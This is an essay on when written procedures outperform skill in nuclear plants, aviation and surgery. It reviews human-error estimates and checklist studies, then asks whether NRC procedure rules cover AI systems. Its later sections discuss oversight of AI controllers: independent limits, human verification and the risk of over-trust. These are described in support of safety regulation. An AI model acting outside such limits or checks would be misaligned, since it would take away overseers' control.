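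On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 struck a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines of the Airbus A320 lost almost all their thrust. About three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the aircraft on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

Sullenberger took over the controls and called for the airline's checklist for the failure of both engines, which First Officer Jeffrey Skiles started. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2010 accident report, this was the most suitable checklist the crew had, and they followed the airline's procedures in choosing it. But its designers had assumed a failure above 20,000 feet, where a crew has time to try restarting the engines and then prepare to land on water. Skiles and Sullenberger completed only about a third of the checklist.

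Skiles spent much of his effort trying to restart engines that were too badly damaged to recover. The crew could not tell this from their instruments. The investigators concluded that the pilots would not have spent time trying to restart the engines if the electronic engine controls had been able to indicate that thrust could not be restored.

Sullenberger almost immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity. This step came so late in the checklist that the crew would not have reached it by following the printed order. The unit kept the electrical supply going, so the flight computers stayed in their normal mode, which includes protection against a stall. The investigators found that starting the unit early had improved the outcome of the landing.

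The investigators still recommended that the FAA require a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude, which they found the pilots would have been more likely to finish. They also found that the captain, under such a heavy workload, had difficulty keeping to his intended speed on the final approach, which contributed to a hard impact and damage to the fuselage. The industry had given pilots little training or guidance on landing on water.

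The recommended checklist fits the pattern that Hale and colleagues describe, in which an accident leads to one more action rule. The checklist is sensible, but it also gives a crew another document to choose from in the first few seconds.

### Does permission to depart weaken the rule?

If operators may depart from a rule whenever they judge it necessary, they can afterwards describe almost any violation as a judgement. Paragraph (x) doesn't define an emergency or list the situations that qualify. The NRC admitted in 1982 that its proposal gave little guidance on this and asked for comments. A critic could argue for keeping the rule absolute and forgiving the few violations that prove justified, because operators would then depart from it only when they were sure enough to risk a penalty.

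The usual reply is that no procedure covers every situation. Public Service Company of Indiana told the NRC that an accident can unfold differently than designers and procedure writers expected, and that listing every permitted departure would be impractical. Arkansas Power & Light warned that specific guidance could rule out a useful action in an unforeseen emergency.

This reply shows that some departures will be necessary, but it doesn't answer the proposal to forgive them later. The better argument against that proposal is that it could cause delay. The reactor manufacturer Combustion Engineering expected that an operator who feared an overly critical review could hesitate to take a necessary action. Consumers Power, a Michigan utility, had a similar worry but drew a different conclusion. It argued that the industry should write a standard because, without guidance, operators would tend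 to wait until much further into an accident than the NRC intended.

The wording can also leave doubt about whom a departure may protect. The Utility Workers Union of America, Local 1-2 (1982), asked whether "public health and safety" included its members at a Consolidated Edison reactor. If pressure in the containment building rose too far, a spray system would release boric acid and, two minutes later, add sodium hydroxide. The union wanted the licence to allow any action needed to protect workers in such an emergency.

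Operators at Texas City routinely departed from the start-up procedure to protect the furnace, which is the best evidence for the critic. But their departures would not have met the conditions of paragraph (x), because they faced no emergency and could have kept the level within its limits by using the automatic valve control. Routine departures that nobody examined weakened the procedure. A rule that makes departures rare, assigns the decision to a named person and requires a report is much less likely to weaken a procedure in this way.

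An absolute rule may still be better where stopping is safe. An electrician who finds a mislabelled breaker loses only time by waiting, and a developer can likewise tell an AI model to fail a task rather than break a rule. The crew of Flight 1549 could not wait for permission, because an aircraft without engine power keeps descending.

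## Evidence on when written steps outperform skill

Most of the evidence on whether written steps prevent errors comes from nuclear risk analysis, simulator studies of control room crews, and hospitals that introduced surgical checklists. The nuclear figures rest partly on judgement, although they look the most precise.

### The chance of missing a step

Risk analysts combine estimates of human error with failure rates for pumps and valves to work out how often a reactor accident might happen. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out a method for this called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), and many later estimates go back to it. The final edition of the *Handbook*, from 1983, gives the chance that a worker will leave out any one step:

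| How the worker uses the procedure | List of up to 10 items | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| With check-off, used correctly | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Without check-off, or with check-off used incorrectly | 3 in 1,000 | 10 in 1,000 |
| Procedure available but not used | 50 in 1,000 | 50 in 1,000 |

Suppose an operator has to return twelve valves to their standby positions after a pump repair, and the written procedure has one step for each valve. If the chance of omitting each step is *p*, independent of the others, the chance of omitting at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^12. That chance is 3.5% if the operator checks off each step, 11.4% if the operator follows the procedure without checking off steps, and 46% if the operator works without the procedure at hand.

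The *Handbook* allows for the list values to be three times too high or too low, and the value without a procedure five times. The chance of at least one omission then ranges from about 1% to 10% with check-off, 4% to 31% without it, and 11% to 97% with no procedure in use. The first two ranges overlap, but whatever pushes one estimate up would probably push the other up too. Swain and Guttmann considered their values good enough to compare procedures within a plant and to make rough comparisons between plants.

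The boundary at ten items is also artificial. Adding an eleventh valve to a list with check-off raises the estimated chance of an omission from about 1% to over 3%, but no real operator's performance changes that abruptly.

Omissions can also be linked. An operator who takes a phone call may skip two neighbouring valves. For steps with a moderate link between them, analysts put the chance of missing the next step after missing one at (1 + 6*p*)/7, where *p* is the chance of missing that step on its own. With check-off on a long list, *p* is 0.3%, and the chance after a first omission is about 15%. This matters a great deal if the two valves belong to a pump and its backup.

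If a task is second nature, the estimated chance of omitting a step when working without the procedure falls from 50 to 10 in 1,000, the same as for a long list without check-off. By these estimates, an expert gains nothing from just reading a long list, but correct check-off still prevents about two-thirds of the omissions.

### Written steps bring errors of their own

*P-203*, an NRC training course (Boring and Gertman, 2016), describes an EPRI method for estimating how likely control room crews are to make errors. By this method, the chance that a crew will miss an instruction with its own numbered step is between 1 and 13 in 1,000, depending on how much the step stands out, whether the crew is using several procedures at once, and whether it keeps its place. The chance rises to 100 in 1,000 if the instruction is buried inside another step.

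That is twice THERP's figure for a worker who doesn't use the procedure at all. The comparison is rough because the EPRI method is for crews responding to an emergency, but it is a good reason to take work package bloat seriously.

How well a crew uses a procedure also depends on the wording and the crew's training. A crew is very unlikely to misread the logic of a plain step. If the step contains "not" and also mixes "and" with "or", the estimated chance of a misreading is 49 in 1,000 for a crew that hasn't practised it on a simulator and 16 in 1,000 for one that has.

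### What the estimates rest on

SPAR-H, a simpler method that Gertman helped develop, starts with a failure rate of 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action. The analyst then multiplies that rate by factors for eight conditions, such as stress and the time available. For an action, the factor is 5 if the procedure is poor, 20 if it is incomplete and 50 if there is none. Low experience or training multiplies the rate by only 3, and high experience or training halves it.

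These factors make sense only for tasks that need a procedure in the first place, so we can't use them to decide which tasks those are. Taken literally, they make a procedure far more valuable than skill, since an expert without one would fail 25 times in 1,000 and a novice with a sound one 3 times. That may be realistic for lining up valves, but it would be absurd for seating a gasket.

SPAR-H assigns a failure rate of 50 in 1,000 to an action with no procedure, the same rate THERP assigns when a procedure exists but nobody uses it. The match only weakly confirms THERP's figure, because most of SPAR-H's factors can be traced to THERP. According to *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, SPAR-H's main documents didn't clearly explain where the factors came from.

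THERP drew on nuclear plants, simulators, process industries, military work, laboratory tasks and expert opinion. It derived many values from related kinds of performance rather than by counting omissions in the task concerned. The ranking of the conditions is plausible, but the exact ratios are informed guesses.

Simulator data have filled only part of this gap. In the 1980s, EPRI researchers observed 117 operator responses at six plants and gathered more than 1,000 data points. They confirmed that crews with less time are more likely to respond too late, but the data didn't support an effect from the other factors they considered. The NRC has since searched the research literature for human error data to support a newer method, IDHEAS-G.

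### When following the procedure was not enough

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, studied what crews do when their procedures don't fully fit the situation. They recorded 22 crews on training simulators at two plants. Half were regular shift crews, and half were administrative staff maintaining their operating licences. Each plant ran its own versions of two emergencies, which produced 38 cases to analyse.

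In one emergency, high-pressure water from the reactor's cooling system leaked into a low-pressure system that removes heat after shutdown. A relief valve sent some of the water to a tank inside the containment building. When the tank burst, the radiation alarms suggested an ordinary leak inside the building, and the procedures sent the crews to the instructions for that kind of leak.

The first plant's procedure eventually told crews to "try and identify and isolate the leakage", but not how. The second plant had a procedure for this kind of leak, but several crews couldn't reach it by following the prescribed route from one procedure to the next. It also gave no help with a further leak, into another cooling system. Most crews at both plants worked out what was happening from diagrams and alarm printouts. They also continued with the emergency procedures because they knew they had to cool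 the reactor and reduce its pressure.

The other emergency began with the loss of the water supply to the steam generators, which normally carry heat away from the reactor. While trying to restore the supply, crews had to open and close a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system. The valve then leaked, although its indicator showed it as closed. Most crews found the leak, even though the procedures gave no guidance on finding it and its early signs looked like the cooling that the crews were causing on purpose.

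At the first plant, nobody could restore the water supply. As conditions grew worse, the crews could start safety injection by hand, but this might delay the return to normal cooling. Their only guidance was a caution that they might need to start injection "if conditions degrade". Most crews didn't realise they had this choice, and few considered the trade-off. Most waited until the plant reached a limit for which the procedure gave clearer instructions.

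The second plant's crews did restore the water supply. The procedures then sent them back to an earlier set of steps, some of which would have cut off the water again. Most crews noticed this and skipped those steps. The procedure writers had foreseen the problem and wrote in a background document that operators would need to use judgement.

In each version of the emergencies, about one crew in ten had difficulty finding the source of the problem and dealing with it. Roth rated these crews lower on communication, coordination and adapting to changes, but she made all the ratings herself, so the link is only suggestive. The crews' discussions offer some support for it, because when a crew replaced an implausible explanation with a better one, the better one came from a different person.

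Roth and colleagues argue that a nuclear plant is too complex for procedure writers to foresee every combination of faults. A critic could instead conclude from these results that the procedures were deficient and the writers should fix them, or that the crews' detective work was unnecessary because the procedures would eventually have led them to prevent core damage.

Each view fits part of the evidence. A clear threshold for starting safety injection would probably have helped crews more than the vague caution did, and the procedure's writers could easily have added one. But they could not have written steps for finding every possible leak. The researchers chose emergencies that would expose gaps, so the study can't show how often gaps occur. It also had no crews working without procedures. The researchers accept that emergency procedures have greatly reduced the need for operators to improvise.

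### The surgical checklist

Surgery provides a more direct test of whether written steps improve on skill alone. Surgical teams already knew to confirm the patient's identity and to count the sponges before closing the wound, but they sometimes forgot. The World Health Organization published safety guidelines for operating theatres, and its researchers turned them into a 19-item checklist.

In a study published in 2009, Haynes and colleagues compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* (2011) reports that the share of patients who died or had a major complication within 30 days fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

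In 2014, Urbach and colleagues published a much larger study of 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada. They compared about 109,000 operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with about 106,000 in the three months after. The adjusted risk of death was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, and the adjusted risk of complications was 3.86% before and 3.82% after. Neither difference was statistically significant.

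The Ontario result is compatible with anything from a reduction of about 20% in the odds of death to a slight increase, so it doesn't show that the checklist was useless. But it rules out an effect in Ontario as large as the one Haynes and colleagues found, where deaths fell by almost half.

One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve, since their death rate was already about half that in the earlier study. Another is that they used the checklist differently. The hospitals in the earlier study had volunteered, and local teams introduced the checklist and trained the staff. Ontario's hospitals had to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they reported using it in nearly every operation, but staff can tick the boxes on a form without doing the checks. Lucian Leape, a surgeon known for his work on patient safety, argued in an editorial that many teams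 had probably not really used it.

The earlier study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements made at the same time could explain part of the change. Staff may have taken more care because researchers were watching.

Reviews have reached different conclusions. The 2011 review found only limited evidence that safety checklists work in acute hospital care. In one of its studies, patients' median stay fell from 7.0 to 3.5 days after a hospital introduced a post-endoscopy checklist, but the reviewers judged the study to be at high risk of bias. *Surgical checklists*, written before the Ontario results, was much more positive. It cited a study of emergency surgery in which deaths fell by 62%, but noted that hospitals sometimes had trouble implementing the checklist.

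A later review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, found mixed results. In one of its American studies, with 6,935 patients, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but deaths across all the specialties hardly changed. The researchers compared infection rates in seven specialties, so a single clear improvement could be partly luck. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024) covers 13 studies, all of which used convenience samples, meaning the patients who happened to be available.

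The checklist probably helps teams that take it seriously and would otherwise often miss its items. Simply requiring hospitals to have one seems to achieve very little, at least where results are already good.

### Rules as limits and rules as resources

Hale and Borys describe two models of workplace rules that lead to different predictions about this evidence. In the top-down model, rules are limits on error-prone workers, so more compliance should mean fewer accidents. In the bottom-up model, rules are a resource for experts to adapt, so strict compliance should fail whenever the situation differs from the plan.

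The top-down model works well for omissions. Surgeons don't need to adapt a sponge count to the circumstances, and an operator has no good reason to leave one of twelve valves in the wrong position. The crews that refused to cut off their own water supply are the best support for the bottom-up model. Flight 1549 supports it too, because the captain started the auxiliary power unit long before the checklist called for it.

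Nuclear risk analysts also assume that operators will sometimes deliberately depart from a procedure. The EPRI method covers cases where a crew believes that a step is wrong, that following it would do harm, and that there is an obvious alternative. The estimated probability that the crew will depart from the step is 100% if the plant has no policy of verbatim compliance, and 50% if it has such a policy and enforces it. These figures are analysts' assumptions rather than counts of real departures, but they suggest that even a strict policy won't reliably make operators follow a step they believe is harmful.

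The Texas City refinery explosion is the strongest evidence against relying only on experts' ability to adapt procedures, because for years nothing showed the operators how dangerous their overfilling was. Workers can adapt a rule safely only if they understand what it protects against and find out when their version goes wrong.

In the second part of their work, Hale and Borys propose a way of managing rules that combines the two models. Managers would monitor how people use the rules and revise the rules with the workers' help. At Texas City, managers would have asked why almost every start-up broke the limits, and then changed either the procedure or the practice.

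### Features that predict a benefit

The number of separate actions in a job is one of the best predictors of whether written steps will outperform skill. For a single action that is second nature, THERP's estimates imply that a short list with check-off reduces the number of jobs with an omission by about 9 in every 1,000. For twelve such actions, the reduction is about 78 in every 1,000, even with the less favourable estimates for a long list. Written steps are therefore much more useful for lining up valves than for tightening one fitting.

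Written steps are also more useful when a missed action leaves no immediate sign. A valve left closed on a standby pump may go unnoticed until an emergency, whereas a mechanic who forgets to reconnect a motor's power will find out as soon as someone tries to start it. Interruptions and shift changes make written steps more useful still, because the next person can't see what the last one forgot.

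Exact values and fixed sequences are also worth writing down, since a mechanic can't know from experience the right torque for an unfamiliar gasket. Written instructions help much less with fine hand movements.

Written steps are least able to replace skill when people have to work out what is wrong. They can still help by stating which limits people must not cross and when they must act. The crews that hesitated over safety injection needed that kind of help, but they also needed to know the plant well enough to recognise a leak that no procedure had led them to expect.

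How often people do a task is a less reliable guide to whether it needs a written procedure than maintenance planners usually assume. Frequent practice reduces the need for explanation, but surgical teams and pilots can still forget steps they perform every day. A short checklist of critical items suits such work better than full instructions or memory alone.

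## Whether existing procedure rules cover actions by AI

The nuclear rules on procedures were written for work done by people. If an AI system closes a valve or replaces a gasket, plant staff need to know whether the job still requires a procedure and whether the allowance for skill still applies. The NRC has commissioned a broad study of how its rules fit AI, but the study mainly examined whether the rules allow the use of AI, which doesn't settle what an AI system has to follow.

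### The gap assessment

In June 2023, the NRC began checking how well its regulations and guides fit AI. The Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit in Texas, did the assessment. Its report came out in October 2024 and covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, according to the NRC.

The researchers started with the guides, which are often more detailed than the regulations. According to the trade journal NEI Magazine, they asked whether a plant could use AI within a guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether it gave enough help in evaluating the AI. They then looked for conflicts in the regulations. They found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories.

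| Category | Potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The guide assumes that an operator or technician acts, where an AI system could act instead |
| Special computations | The guide gives too little help in evaluating calculations made with AI |
| Preoperational and initial testing | AI systems may need tests that the guide doesn't include |
| Habitability under autonomous operation | The guide protects people in the control room, but a plant that runs itself may only need to protect equipment |
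| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | The guide assumes that people do the routine tests (the largest category) |
| Software for safety-related uses | The guide is adequate for AI but may need additions |
| Radiation safety support | The guide implies that only certified professionals may do certain tasks |
| Training and human factors | It is unclear whether operators should still train on functions that AI performs, or need a switch for taking over |

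Wording that implies manual action matters most for procedures, and the 1978 list in Regulatory Guide 1.33 contains such wording. Its alarm procedures, for example, separate what happens automatically from what the operator should do, which leaves no obvious place for an AI system that chooses a response.

The regulations depend less on human workers than the guides do. The institute found that most requirements specify that an action should be completed, but not the role of humans in it. The NRC concluded that its framework is generally sufficient for AI. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the agency, described the regulations in February 2025 as "fairly flexible enough to adapt".

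Suppose a regulation requires a pump test every three months but doesn't specify who must do it. An AI system could run the test without breaking the regulation. But that omission doesn't establish how detailed the AI system's instructions must be or who is responsible for a mistake.

### Guidance since the assessment

The institute made six recommendations. Four were for new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and the documentation of computations. The institute thought new guides on these common issues would be more practical than adding passages on AI to dozens of existing ones. The other two recommendations were to study other federal agencies' work and to run a pilot programme.

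An NRC working group then compared nine ways of providing guidance. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reported its preferences in September 2025. The group favoured five kinds of document:

- a technical report in the NRC's NUREG series
- a research information letter, which passes research results to other NRC staff
- interim staff guidance for people who review applications
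- a desk guide for staff
- a single regulatory guide for all uses of AI

It found four other options less desirable: revising the existing guides one by one, relying on AI standards from professional societies, changing nothing, and writing new regulations. It based this ranking on the uses of AI it knew of and on how mature the technology was in the nuclear industry. The institute had already found that existing AI standards did not readily address the gaps.

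The group had good reason to reject doing nothing. Dennis noted that without guidance, applicants and reviewers find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete. But none of the five preferred documents would by itself create a legal duty for a plant. They could explain how NRC staff interpret the existing rules on procedures, but they couldn't change those rules.

The group also recommended that each subject area choose its own format, starting with topics such as online monitoring and cyber-security. The NRC's later work has followed that order. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) described an exercise in which one national laboratory prepares a mock application for an AI safety system and another develops a way to evaluate it. In March 2026 the report was still a draft under review, according to the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial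 Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

In February 2026 the NRC published a report on how closely to examine systems that monitor the condition of equipment. Under its approach, the level of examination depends on the equipment's importance to risk, what the monitoring does, the significance of a failure, and how proven the technology is. By May, NRC staff were developing a framework for monitoring systems that use machine learning. Such systems mostly give advice, so this work doesn't settle what should govern an AI system that acts.

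The NRC's *FY26 AI Strategic Plan* covers the agency's own use of AI. In November 2026, the NRC's web page on its work in this field, *Super Intelligence*, listed planning for its own use of AI, a steering committee and a September workshop as accomplishments, but it listed no guidance for plants. The page's title follows a presidential order of 29 September 2026, under which the NRC is replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" for the same technologies.

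### An argument from the wording

Until the NRC provides guidance, a plant has to work from the existing texts. The following is one interpretation of their wording, not settled law.

1. Criterion V attaches the duty to have a document to the activity, whoever does it.
2. Item 9(a) of the 1978 list attaches the allowance for skill to "qualified maintenance personnel".
3. An AI system is not personnel.
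4. An AI system doing safety-related maintenance therefore needs a document, just as a mechanic does, but the plant can't use the allowance to leave out the detailed steps.

Suppose an AI-controlled robot replaces the gasket on a safety injection pump. A mechanic may need only one line with the part number and torque. For the robot, the plant would also have to write down how to clean the joint, seat the gasket and tighten the bolts, unless it could justify a shorter document in some other way.

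A plant that can't rely on item 9(a) might still be able to give a robot a one-line maintenance document. Criterion V only requires a document "appropriate to the circumstances", and item 9(a) is one accepted reason for keeping a maintenance document short. The plant could instead offer an inspector its own evidence that the robot does the job properly from one line. On this reading, the plant itself has to justify the short document, whereas the NRC has already accepted much of the justification for a mechanic.

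### Equipment or worker

A plant's engineers would probably object that this argument treats software as a worker, while the NRC treats it as equipment. The system that automatically shuts down a reactor is more important to safety than almost any repair, yet nobody writes a procedure for it to follow. Engineers design it, other engineers verify the design, and the plant tests it. Appendix B has a separate criterion for design control. The institute's finding that the guides on safety-related software are adequate for AI also supports this objection.

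They are right about fixed automation. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US, explains how it differs from autonomy. An automatic system does a specific task by predefined rules, such as shutting down the reactor when the pressure passes a limit. An autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody programmed it for or anticipated. Reviewers can check a fixed rule before anyone installs it. They can also check how an autonomous system was built and tested, but not the decisions it has yet to make.

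An AI controller that only holds one flow at its target is close to ordinary equipment, but an AI agent that receives a work order for a relay one day and a pump cooler the next is much closer to a worker. The people who reviewed the agent's design can't have known that this cooler needs a gasket with holes, so somebody has to supply that information with the job. Design control doesn't replace the work instruction, just as a plant that controls the calibration of a torque wrench still has to tell the mechanic what torque to use.

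Treating AI as equipment also creates work for the plant. The three regulators expect that AI systems may need frequent maintenance because a plant's data can drift from the training data. Retraining can fix this but may introduce new errors. If the AI system is equipment, retraining changes its design, and the plant has to review the change. A plant that classified AI as equipment to avoid writing procedures might have to do as much reviewing as before.

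### Code as an approved procedure

Another objection is that the plant has already written the procedure as code. The code sets out how to do the task, authorised people review and approve it before use, and Criterion V doesn't specify the type of document.

This argument is persuasive for an ordinary program. Suppose a program closes valve A, waits for the pressure to fall below 50 pounds per square inch, and then opens valve B. An engineer can read each step and check the limit. The program also won't skip a step because of a phone call, which is the kind of error place-keeping is meant to prevent.

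It is much less persuasive for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. A reviewer can't tell from those numbers which valve the network will close. In 2024 the three regulators considered it infeasible to interpret transparently how an AI system's output relates to its inputs. Approving a network based on its test results is more like qualifying a worker than approving a procedure.

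An AI agent that takes instructions in ordinary language is a mixed case, because reviewers can read the instructions. But those instructions are then the procedure the agent follows, so pointing to them is a way of complying with the duty rather than an objection to it.

The NRC's draft Appendix T could give this objection a better legal basis for some new plants. The companies running them might argue that an approved AI system counts as one of the appendix's "other appropriate means" of doing work.

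### Who counts as personnel

The NRC could also decide that "personnel" includes an AI system that has passed suitable tests. This wouldn't require a new regulation, because the word is in a guide. But even if the guide were revised, its 1978 edition would still apply to licences with the standard wording, so an official interpretation of the old wording would be quicker than a revision.

A plant might not need to stretch the word "personnel". Item 9(a) exempts skills, and it mentions personnel to identify the exempt skills as those that qualified maintenance workers normally have. If fitting a gasket is such a skill, a plant could argue that it remains one when a robot does the fitting. This is a fair reading of the sentence, and it is a bigger threat to the argument than stretching "personnel".

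The best reply is that the NRC referred to the trade because supervisors know roughly how mechanics learn to fit gaskets and what mistakes they make. A robot can fit a gasket just as well without learning the way a mechanic does, so its failures may be harder to anticipate. Testing might make up for this, but that depends on how reliable the AI is, which nobody can determine from the wording of a 1978 guide.

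Reinterpretation is less useful where a rule requires a particular kind of person to do the work. The institute found that radiation safety guides imply that only certified professionals may do certain tasks, and that this reflects the underlying regulations. Letting an AI system do those tasks independently might therefore require changing the regulations, one of the options the working group wanted to avoid.

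The argument is strongest for AI agents that do varied maintenance jobs under work orders. It is weak for a permanently installed controller with one narrow task, because design control already fits such a system. For systems between these cases, a cautious plant would prepare a document for the work and also put the software through design control, because neither review covers everything the other does.

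### Plants that need no human action

Part 53, a newer set of US rules, goes further in letting a reactor run without human help. It is an optional licensing route that took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*.

Part 53 has a category called self-reliant-mitigation facilities, for plants that can limit an accident without anyone doing anything. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, from the government's online edition of the regulations, sets five criteria:

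1. The plant meets its safety limits without relying on human action.
2. Its risk assessment shows that it can limit the accidents analysed without human action.
3. The division of tasks between people and machines leaves no safety function dependent on human action.
4. The plant's response relies only on features that credible human errors can't disable and that people won't have to operate by hand if equipment fails.
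5. No important human action is needed as an extra layer of protection.

A reactor might qualify to be staffed by "generally licensed reactor operators" if it loses heat through its walls fast enough to stay cool with every pump stopped. These operators work under a general licence in the rules instead of each applying to the NRC for an individual one.

The criteria don't mention AI. If a plant depended on an AI system to open a cooling valve during an accident, it would need no human action and so could meet most of the criteria as written, although the category seems intended for plants protected by physics and robust engineering. The NRC could still treat the AI system as safety equipment and demand strong evidence that it works. The fourth criterion also protects safety features only from human errors. A plant that gives AI access to those features should apply the same test to the AI's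 errors.

Part 53 also keeps people in charge of some actions. A plant may not let "anyone" without the right operator's licence manipulate its controls. Other equipment that may affect the reactor's power can generally be operated only while a licensed person monitors the plant. The rule doesn't specify who or what operates that equipment, so an AI system could start a pump of this kind while a licensed person monitored the plant. When workers move fuel in the core, a licensed person must normally supervise directly and have no other duties.

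The ban on unlicensed people at the controls could mean that only licensed people may operate them, or it could apply only to people, not to automatic systems. The provisions on load following support the second reading. In load following, a plant automatically changes its output to match demand in response to outside signals. This would be of little use if no automatic system could change the reactor's power. The older reactor rules don't currently allow load following, according to *Navigating Nuclear* by the law firm K&L Gates (2026).

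Part 53 permits load following if a protection system with cautious limits, an automated control system or a licensed operator can immediately refuse a demand that would endanger the plant. The requirement for a licensed person to monitor other equipment doesn't apply during load following. If grid demand rises while a cooling pump is out of service, the control system can refuse the increase without an operator.

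The rule doesn't specify whether the automated control system may use AI. It also doesn't require the system that refuses demands to be separate from the one that follows them. If one AI system did both, a single error about the plant's condition could lead it to accept a demand it should refuse. A simple independent limit on power would remove much of that risk.

The duty to have procedures is only partly tied to human work. eCFR's *Procedures and guidelines* requires a programme of procedures that covers plant operations and maintenance, and it doesn't mention who does them. That supports the argument from Criterion V. But the programme must include emergency operating procedures only if the plant has developed them "to address the role of human actions". A plant whose AI system responds to accidents might therefore have no emergency procedures, and the response would depend entirely on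 the design review. A licensed person would still have to approve any emergency departure from the licence.

### Joint work by regulators

The three regulators' 2024 paper is explicitly neither a requirement nor guidance. Its main tool is a chart that sorts AI systems by how serious a failure could be and how independently the system acts. Plants may have more flexibility with low-consequence systems, though the regulators warn that risks can be indirect. For high-consequence systems, the regulators care most about whether someone can verify the output before it takes effect.

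An AI system that helps plan maintenance on safety equipment can have serious effects, but people usually have time to check its output. An AI system that controls or protects the reactor may leave no time for checks, so either it has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the damage. For example, a conventional controller could block any AI command outside a safe range. The regulators suggest that people could then trust the wider system instead of the AI component.

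This gives plants a better reason for strict control than any argument about whether AI counts as personnel. But the chart has no scale for either measure, and it doesn't specify when an action needs a procedure. The regulators also warn that people may trust an AI system completely and stop checking it, so its position on the chart can change even if its software stays the same.

At an NRC workshop in September 2024, companies asked for a setting in which they and the regulator could work through safety-related uses of AI together (Lamb, *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Regulatory*). The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency now runs such a project, called RegLab. It is due to last from March 2025 to September 2027 and is supported by regulators from countries including the US, the UK, Canada, France and Japan (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025, *International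 Regulatory Sandbox*).

For the first exercise, regulators, plant operators and technology companies examined a hypothetical AI system that looks for anomalies in a plant's live data. They built a mock safety case and discussed it in two workshops. According to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants wanted AI systems to "show their working" in a form that others could audit. They concluded that an explanation alone was not enough where a failure could seriously affect safety.

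Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes a harder version of the case, in which a plant uses AI to justify running closer to its operating limits. Participants in the exercise wanted several different barriers, such as fixed rules or a physics model to check the AI system's output. They also suggested using the industry's long experience with human decisions to set expectations for decisions by AI. That would be a reasonable starting point for tests, but it doesn't make the AI system a qualified worker. The exercise gathered informed opinions about an invented case, so it can't show how such a system would perform at a plant.

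The second exercise is more relevant to procedures. In May 2026, about 40 participants from eight countries met in Jeju, Korea, to consider AI agents that plan maintenance. They examined both human-supervised and fully autonomous versions within the US industry's standard processes for equipment reliability and work management. NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) says a public report on the findings will follow.

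Such an agent can affect safety even though it never touches a pump. The three regulators give the example of an AI system that cuts back maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, which shuts down the reactor and makes the safety systems operate more often than they should. Maintenance planners also decide how detailed the instructions for each job are, so an autonomous planner could end up making that choice for human mechanics, even if the plant never lets it carry out a repair.

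## Whether an AI system can have qualified skill

A plant that gives an AI system a one-line instruction relies on the system's skill for everything the line leaves out. EPRI takes a mechanic's skill to mean consistently error-free work without written steps. Plants accept that skill because someone has tested it, the mechanic performs steadily, mistakes come to light in time, and any that nobody catches do little harm. Researchers published enough test results in 2026 to check AI systems roughly against each of these conditions, although many of the models they tested are older than the best now available.

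### Tested competence

Future operators of US reactors used to take the NRC's Generic Fundamentals Examination, which had 50 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 80%. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, gave 14 of these exams to Gemma 4 31B, a Google model small enough to run on one workstation. It answered 52% of the questions correctly and passed none of the exams. The researchers then trained it on 3,577 other exam questions with worked answers and let it look up passages in DOE handbooks. With these changes it passed eight exams, with an overall score just under 80%.

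Hwang and colleagues point out that nobody would call a person with that record reliably qualified. But a human candidate has to pass only once, and someone whose knowledge is right at the pass mark will pass about half the time. The exam also omits emergency procedures and the plant's technical specifications. Human candidates have to pass a separate written exam for their own site and an operating test. The result is weak evidence about the strongest models, which the researchers left out because many plants can't send their data to outside servers.

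After its extra training, the model answered 83% of the text-only questions correctly but 68% of those with a figure. The two sets of questions differed in other ways too, so the figures may not explain the whole gap, but a plant should check how well a model reads piping diagrams before letting it work from them.

*PHMForge* (2026) is closer to maintenance work. Its 99 tasks include diagnosing faults in industrial equipment and estimating how long a machine will last. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80.8% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 64.6%, including 8 of the 13 safety tasks.

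### Following a written procedure

Knowing how a pump works is different from being able to carry out a procedure on it. *SOP-Bench* (2025), a set of tests by Subhrangshu Nandi and colleagues, gives an AI agent a standard operating procedure, software tools and a case to process, such as a shipment of dangerous goods. In the original tests, two common agent designs succeeded in an average of 27% and 48% of tasks. When the agents had many more tools than they needed, they chose the wrong ones nearly every time.

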